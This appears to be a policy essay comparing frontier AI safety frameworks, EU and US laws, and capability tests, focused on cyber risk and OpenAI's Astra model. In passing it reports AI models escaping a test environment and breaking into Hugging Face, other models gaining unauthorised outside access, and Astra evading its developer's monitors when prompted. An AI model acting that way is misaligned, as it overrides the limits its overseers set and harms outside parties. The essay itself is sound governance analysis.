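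Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the commitment before keeping it had the drawbacks the argument describes. That can be defended, since a company that expects to break a promise under pressure should say so beforehand. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for giving notice, but argues that it still broke promises people had relied on, and so made future coordination between laboratories and governments harder. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions of the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but Mowshowitz replies that walking back even a soft promise does harm.

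Anthropic has not promised to carry on regardless. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and the current text, version 3.4, still commits it to delay in two situations. Both concern models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead of every competitor, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
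- If all the competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

This does not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. A pause would set Anthropic back most in that situation, and outsiders would most want a guarantee there. The change also makes METR's count of eight developers with conditions for halting development out of date, because METR used Anthropic's older text.

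The policy still has some effect. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

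### OpenAI delays and then releases Astra

OpenAI's Astra is the best example so far of a company applying its framework at the highest level. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find flaws that nobody knew about in many well-defended critical systems, and turn them into working attacks of every level of severity.
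- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish.

OpenAI fears that one person with such a model could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems. Someone could also use the model against OpenAI's own infrastructure.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. Without waiting for proof, it paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios suggested in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* that this could be the first time a frontier laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns.

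OpenAI's second reason for caution was that in July, other OpenAI models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards, on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. These are substantial sacrifices for a company racing its competitors, and they count against the idea that the frameworks are only for show.

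On the same day, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. The company wanted the framework to cover training as well as deployment more fully. But when it decided on Astra's release two weeks later, it still used the April 2025 definition of Critical. In that version, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but Astra became Critical before the update.

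OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reported that Astra met the Critical threshold, partly because it had broken through a hardened browser and operating system in expert-led tests, but that the company could release it because its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". These safeguards had to stop malicious users and contain the model if it took harmful actions by itself. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and monitoring were meant to catch some of the requests it did not refuse.

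This is a clear improvement, but the framework has no pass mark for refusals that would settle whether 91.5% is enough. OpenAI weighed the figure together with the other layers, and someone who wanted more certainty could read the same evidence correctly and reach the opposite verdict.

The company released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. It initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Anthropic had separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5 in much the same way.

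Whether OpenAI followed its own rule about halting development is debatable. It continued some training and testing of Astra throughout August, under tighter controls. OpenAI could argue that the rule applies to a model that has reached Critical, and that its safeguards were ready by the time it found that Astra had done so. But the company itself decides when to make that finding, which gives it considerable control over when the rule applies.

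Anthropic came to a different conclusion that month. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after somebody mistakenly gave them internet access. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Anthropic held that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Both companies may have been right, since their models and incidents differed, but the frameworks do not provide a way to tell.

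### Grading the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI tried to measure how much the frameworks commit companies to doing. They graded twelve developers' documents on 65 weighted criteria they adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company looks for risks, measures them and responds to them, and who oversees the process. They recorded a score for each company on each criterion, with their reasons and supporting quotations.

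Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Judging a young industry against nuclear power is harsh, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. Comparing the companies with each other is more useful. A developer that adopted every best practice found among the twelve would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where companies could adopt practices from other industries without waiting for new research. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors.

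Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. This supports the complaint about phrases like "acceptable level", since a capability threshold is of limited use to outsiders who don't know what level of risk it is meant to prevent. The researchers also found that some companies had weakened commitments in later versions without clear justification.

The researchers scored only written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it commits to. They graded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and the scoring involved judgement. The study came out in December 2025, before Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and before Google's April update, so its scores for those companies do not apply to the current texts.

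### Companies as judges in their own cause

An obvious objection to this process is that the developer chooses which harm to test for, sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the result is good enough, but earns money from the deployment only if it decides yes. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were also both preparing to sell shares to the public. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of their efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment internally.

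The companies can reply that outsiders see much of the evidence. OpenAI promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra's capabilities. It also publishes a system card with each major model, describing the tests and their results. These disclosures can be unflattering. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), for example, reported that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and shares an unredacted copy with at least 200 employees. Any external reviewers it brings in must have no financial interest in the company and can publish their disagreements.

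Outside scrutiny makes it harder for a company to exaggerate its safeguards or play down what a model can do, but it has less effect on the final decision, because outside testers have no vote on how much risk to accept. The companies also keep some control over when outsiders get involved. OpenAI's framework calls for independent testing if the company decides that a deployment warrants it. Anthropic has to obtain a full external review only if a model crosses its threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Even then, it can go ahead without waiting for the reviewers' comments.

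Anthropic accepts part of the objection. It says in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate.

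## How laws define an unsafe deployment

Anthropic would like outsiders to have the final say over deployment, but few laws give it to them. The European Union can order a company to withdraw a frontier model because of the risk it creates. California requires the company to publish its own risk assessment but lets it decide whether to release the model, and New York will do much the same from January 2027. Several bills in Congress would let the federal government halt a model, but none has passed.

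Legal definitions of danger typically name a harm and often set a minimum size for it, such as a number of deaths. They also specify how much the model must contribute to the harm and how likely it must be, and some exclude help that people could get elsewhere. Someone must then decide whether a particular model meets the definition, and the law gives that person certain powers, which may be limited to collecting a report.

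Most of these laws also use a cruder filter, the amount of computing power used to train the model. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in its riskiest class. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) argues that computing power is a useful screen because a company can measure it and knows it before training begins, but that it does not define risk. Better methods produce more capable models with less computing power, and changes after training can alter what a model can do while using little computing power. California also counts the computing power used for these changes, but this makes little difference when the amount is small.

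### The European Union can order a recall

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93* partly defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. Elsewhere, the Act defines those as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

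This is the broadest definition of the group. It covers harms that involve no attacker, and it sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage in euros. But a company can't tell from it how much risk is too much.

The European Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Companies may comply in other ways, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed the Code. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation.

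For each risk, the company sets tiers in advance, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. Before release, the company determines the model's tier and how far safeguards reduce the risk. It must also leave a safety margin to allow for gaps in its tests, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains. If the risk is still unacceptable, the company must not go ahead. It has to add safeguards, or restrict or withhold the model, and then reassess the risk. The chapter, published by the European Commission (2025), often requires at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a company can conclusively rule out the risk with simpler ones.

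This closely resembles the developers' own frameworks, and the company still decides where to set the tiers. But the company must send its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and the Commission can then disagree.

*Article 93* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a company reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission may also request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are called requests, a company that ignores one faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The clause on recalls has no risk threshold of its own. The Commission only has to find the measure "necessary and appropriate", which gives it broad discretion.

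The Commission will probably start with what the Act calls a structured dialogue, which it can open before requesting anything. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that if the company offers commitments during the dialogue, the Commission can make them legally binding. Companies don't need the Commission's permission to release a model, so a dangerous model could be on sale for some time before anybody acts.

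The power to order a recall is also new. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the Commission had to wait another year to enforce them. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone enforcement for general-purpose models. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, reports that the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and will use its formal powers if those fail.

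### California and New York require disclosure

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main term is "catastrophic risk", which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute, gives in full. It means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

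- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition is much easier to apply than the EU's, but it has odd gaps. A hacker who uses a model step by step to shut down a power grid is providing human oversight, so the second item doesn't cover the attack. A thousand separate frauds that cost $2 million each would not count either, because no single one reaches $1 billion. The statute also defines the size of the harm exactly but does not specify how probable a disaster must be before the risk is "material".

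The statute's definition also excludes information that is already publicly available in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A company can therefore excuse dangerous information from its model by showing that a textbook contains it, but not by showing that a rival's chatbot provides it. Companies' own frameworks partly allow the second excuse.

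The developer decides whether its model poses a catastrophic risk. A large developer, defined as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a framework that describes its thresholds, its safeguards and how it reviews them when deciding whether to deploy a model. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessment. It may redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger security.

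The developer must also comply with its own framework. If it promises there not to release a model without adequate safeguards, releasing one anyway breaks the law, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. However, the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and the statute sets no minimum safety standard. A developer could therefore openly describe its model as a catastrophic risk and still release it lawfully, provided its framework allowed this.

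New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 removed this prohibition and a requirement for annual independent audits. They also replaced "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes wording from the final law that is nearly identical to California's.

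This lowered the minimum number of casualties from 100 to more than 50. It also broadened the test of causation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the original law required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, while the new wording requires only a material contribution. New York's law therefore now covers more risks, although it does less to address them.

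The one remaining bar on deployment concerns paperwork. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, some of its owners and people to contact. The rule doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is, so a company with a very dangerous model could satisfy it by filing the statement and paying the fee. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will be able to write further rules, including "additional reporting or publication requirements", so the disclosures may become more demanding.

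### The tests that lawmakers dropped

New York's deleted prohibition resembled one in an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would "cause or materially enable" a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Unlike SB 53, SB 1047 covered a cyberattack even if a human hacker directed it throughout. The developer would have judged the risk first, but the state's attorney general could have sued the developer.

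American courts already use the word "unreasonable" to decide whether drivers and manufacturers were careless. Under this standard, they can weigh the chance and size of a harm against the burden of preventing it, and take account of new facts, such as better safeguards or a rival's release. But a developer might not find out what counts as unreasonable until it had released the model and somebody had sued.

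Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He then convened a working group. The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn the group's recommendations on transparency, incident reports and whistleblowers into law.

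SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, does not really answer his objection. It has a similar threshold, covering only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and contains no prohibition. The legislature wrote into it that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and need another law. A transparency law can still do some good, since regulators know very little about these models without it, but it depends on companies responding to embarrassment or the threat of later lawsuits.

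President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had taken a third approach in 2023. It covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning large, broadly trained models that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. The order's examples of such tasks included helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception.

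A model met this definition even if its developer provided it with safeguards against dangerous uses. The order told the Commerce Department to require developers to report on their training, how they protected the weights and the results of their safety tests, but it did not block releases. Including models with safeguards makes sense when the purpose is to inform the government, because a jailbreak or a theft can remove safeguards, and officials would want to know what the model can do without them. The definition would make less sense as a rule for blocking releases, because a capable model would stay in the category however good its safeguards were.

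President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its closest successor is Executive Order 14409, which is voluntary and covers models based on their cyber abilities.

### The bills in Congress

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 is a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in the summer of 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares it with the state laws and finds that it borrowed most of their disclosure rules. The draft dropped their requirement that the harm come from a single incident, so the combined harm from a thousand small frauds would have counted if the model's conduct otherwise qualified. Licensed outside auditors would have checked large developers every six months. The draft would also have barred states for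 three years from regulating model development.

Obernolte and Trahan developed part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July with four other members, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and the developer could then go to court.

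These are good protections against a hasty or political order, especially because each order must state what the developer has to do to get it lifted. The bill would also make this process the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official who cited another reason, such as export control, might be able to avoid this process.

The definitions are weaker than the procedure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of disaster. On a literal reading, any such risk that exists today is "present", even if the disaster is years away, so "imminent" adds almost nothing. A court might well read the term more strictly because the power is so drastic.

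The bill uses a different standard for routine checks. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to assess whether their safeguards keep a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of both. This resembles Anthropic's test, except that an outsider would apply it. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary.

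Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would instead let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to cut off users or shut a system down after a "covered incident." One kind of incident is conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Others require no deaths or damage, such as a system hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal that nobody gave it.

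Waiting for an incident gives the government firmer evidence than a forecast, but it does little to prevent harm if the first incident is a catastrophe. The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI was testing its models when they broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI could argue that even this real attack on an outside firm was not a covered incident.

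The most restrictive proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of the abilities the Act uses to define superintelligence, including speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without authorisation and continuing to run when a human tries to shut it down. Current models already have the first two abilities to some extent, so how broadly the Act would apply depends heavily on how many of the criteria a model has to meet.

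None of these bills is close to becoming law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. The July version would have blocked states from adding their own rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. Under the rewrite, states could keep stricter laws, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), although Trahan has released only a summary. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

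### One model under every definition

Suppose a large American company builds a model called Locksmith, which helps security experts find flaws in software. The experts direct it step by step, and its safeguards make it refuse to attack live targets. A rival already offers the public a model that finds almost as many flaws. The company and the model are big enough for all of these laws to apply.

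| Law | Minimum harm | Model's contribution | Likelihood | Does it discount help available elsewhere? | Who can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No figure | Risk specific to frontier-level abilities | "Actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects | No express rule | The Commission |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | "Materially contribute" | "Foreseeable and material" | Yes, for information, but ignores other foundation models | Nobody on grounds of risk |
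| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties or, for cyberattacks, $500 million in damage | "Cause or materially enable" | "Unreasonable risk" | Yes, for information, but ignores other covered models | A court |
| Executive Order 14110 (rescinded) | No figure | High performance at dangerous tasks | "Serious risk" | No | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Same as SB 53 | "Materially contribute" | "Present or impending" | Yes, possibly including rival models | The Secretary of Commerce |
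| AI Kill Switch Act (pending) | 10 deaths or $100 million for some incidents, none for others | The system's own conduct | Incident has already happened | No | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after an incident |

In the EU, Locksmith would count as a model with systemic risk. The rival's model would not change this, because the category covers every model that matches the most advanced ones. The Code treats automated discovery of software flaws as part of the cyber risk, so the company would have to assign Locksmith to a tier and decide whether its safeguards were good enough. The rival's model might matter later if the Commission considered a recall, because a recall is harder to call "necessary" when attackers could switch to an almost equal tool.

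Under California and New York law, Locksmith as described would not pose a catastrophic risk, because it has nothing to do with the listed weapons, remains under its users' control, and works under a human expert's supervision. The company would only have to publish its reports and, in New York, file its disclosure statement. Locksmith might pose a catastrophic risk if some customers left it running unattended and it could carry out an attack despite its safeguards.

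SB 1047 would have treated Locksmith more seriously, because a human hacker could use the flaws it finds to attack a power grid or a water system. The company would have had to ask whether that risk was unreasonable. The rival's model would probably have helped the company's case, since it means Locksmith adds little to what the hacker can already do. Under Executive Order 14110, the company would have had to report Locksmith if someone could easily modify it to exploit flaws as well as find them, regardless of its safeguards or the rival's model.

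The Kill Switch Act would not let the government block Locksmith's release, because there has been no incident.

The rival's model matters most under the FRONTIER Act. That bill adds "cyber weapon" to California's list of weapons without defining the term, so it could cover Locksmith even with an expert in charge. But the bill counts only "assistance that is not publicly available". The company could argue that the rival's service is public, so only Locksmith's small extra ability counts. The government could reply that a separate clause on public information doesn't count other foundation models, as California's doesn't, and that Congress meant the same rule to apply here. The wording favors the company, since the clause on assistance has no such exception. Even so, the few flaws that only Locksmith can find might be the most useful to an attacker, because nobody using the rival's model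 would have found and fixed them.

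## Restricting a model for what it can do

A capability-based justification rests on what a model is able to do, whoever uses it. Someone applying it to Locksmith would look at how many flaws the model can find and how serious they are, and would ignore the customers and the rival's product. The argument runs as follows:

1. The model can do X, such as breaking into a well-defended company network by itself.
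2. X can cause severe harm.
3. Nobody can rely on safeguards to contain X.
4. So the developer or a government should limit access to the model.

The conclusion depends on the third premise. In September 2026, OpenAI accepted the first two premises about Astra but largely rejected the third, and it released the model with only its most advanced cyber abilities held back.

The argument for restricting a model based on what it can do is attractive because, before release, a developer can test the model's abilities but can only guess who will use it and for what. The argument therefore depends on the quality of the tests.

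### How testers measure an ability

The cheapest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that a computer can usually score. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses 95 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI also looks at how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can finish. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of tasks that models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that projection too, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. AISI calls these measures inexact, because AI struggles with some tasks that people finish quickly but easily completes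 others that people find hard.

Benchmarks also become less useful over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found that most saturate within years or even months, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum. Astra, for example, scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score shows that a model has at least the ability the benchmark measures, but not how much more it has. Some of the flaws might also have been in Astra's training data.

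OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra managed to run code of its choice on the target much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing far less text. It also found and used two zero-days, flaws that the software's makers did not know about. Astra could hardly have memorised these, so they are better evidence of its ability than the perfect score. OpenAI ran these tests with the access it planned for vetted defenders, and ordinary users get a more restricted version.

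A cyber range is a more realistic test, in which the model has to carry out a whole attack step by step on a simulated computer network. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish its 32-step range, The Last Ones. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Later that spring, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which also completed a second range that no model had finished before. An assessment of one version may therefore be out of date before the model is widely available.

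Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different abilities, and a model can improve at them at different rates. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* The review found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped, to about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Anyone who wants to restrict a model for its "cyber capabilities" should specify which capabilities they mean, such as finding flaws or exploiting them.

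### The Zero Energy test

AISI spent five months building a harder range, called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has much stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a route for an attacker to find. The model starts on a machine connected to the network, without login details, and must recover a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research systems. AISI gave the models no guidance beyond this goal.

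Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra, the earlier version, succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The newer Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the earlier one. Both models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges.

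Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists them:

- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking in from outside.
- Automated software protected the machines, but no security team was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- AISI had switched off a group of Windows security features that did not work well in the simulation.
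- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models also ran with their safeguards disabled. This is the right way to measure an ability, but the result doesn't show how often a member of the public could get the same help.

Other conditions may have made the test harder than real life. The network had no real users to trick and none of the forgotten old machines that give attackers an easy way in. AISI regards the models' results as a minimum and thinks a bigger budget, better tools or a human guide could have improved them. On balance, the test is strong evidence that these models can take over a hardened network from a position inside it when nobody is monitoring it, but much weaker evidence that they could get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately.

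### Attempts on real software

The most convincing tests use real products. In expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that began when the browser opened a web page. The attack escaped the sandbox, which isolates code the browser doesn't trust, and ran commands on the computer itself. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control of the system.

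OpenAI chose and reported those tests, so results from outsiders are a useful check. The security firm Irregular gave Astra real software and hardware to attack, in a set of challenges called FrontierCyber. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the following success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
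| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to what is difficult for a model. The results confirm a large improvement. They also show that a model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity and still fail all of an outside tester's hardest tasks.

### Why training compute is a poor substitute

Tests like these are slow and expensive, which is part of why lawmakers screen models by training compute, the computing power used to train them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended using training compute to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then using tests and risk assessments to help choose safeguards.

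Training compute has become less reliable even as a first filter. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training took up 90–99% of all training compute, and more pre-training consistently produced a stronger model, according to Epoch AI. Developers now also make models much more capable in other ways, such as distillation and training them to reason. Some of these methods use compute that the current rules often fail to count. Developers can also let a model reason for longer when it answers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) identifies this as a problem for laws that assume progress comes from larger training runs.

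On 4 December 2026, Anthropic gave the clearest evidence so far of how poorly compute now predicts a model's ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some used far fewer, and some of the models below 10²⁶ advanced the frontier. The California and New York laws set their threshold at 10²⁶, so most of the year's Claude models would fall outside their definition of a frontier model.

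Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew the same lesson. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the proposal more credible. But a lower threshold covers more models that pose little danger. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and most of them will presumably be well behind the frontier by then.

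OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure in November 2026, called pretraining loss. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower number is better. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Unlike compute, loss does reflect better methods of pre-training. It misses everything that happens in the second stage, though, as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out. Figures for OpenAI's models in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* show how much that can be:

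| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on a combined index of capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Kaplan would instead combine several measures, including tests of the finished model and of its ability to evade monitoring. So there doesn't seem to be an easy substitute for testing what a model can do.

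### When tests cannot rule an ability out

Showing that a model has an ability is easier than showing that it lacks one. A working attack proves the ability, but a failed attempt might only mean that the testers gave the model too little time or the wrong tools. Some developers therefore treat a model as over a threshold when their tests cannot rule that out. OpenAI did this with Astra in August 2026, tightening its controls 25 days before it concluded that the model was Critical. If it had waited for proof, its staff would have spent most of August working with a Critical model under weaker controls.

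Extra precautions can be worth taking even when the model is probably below the threshold. Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold, H the expected harm if it is and the developer takes no extra precautions, and C the cost of those precautions. If the precautions would prevent the harm, they are worth taking when p × H > C, or equivalently when p > C/H. If H is 100 times C, a 2% chance that the model is over the threshold is enough.

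Nobody knows p or H with any precision. The rule also has no natural limit, because no test can completely exclude an ability. An official who wanted to block a model for another reason could always say that the danger had not been ruled out. A more defensible version would require some positive evidence first. OpenAI had such evidence in August, when Astra was already doing well on its tests.

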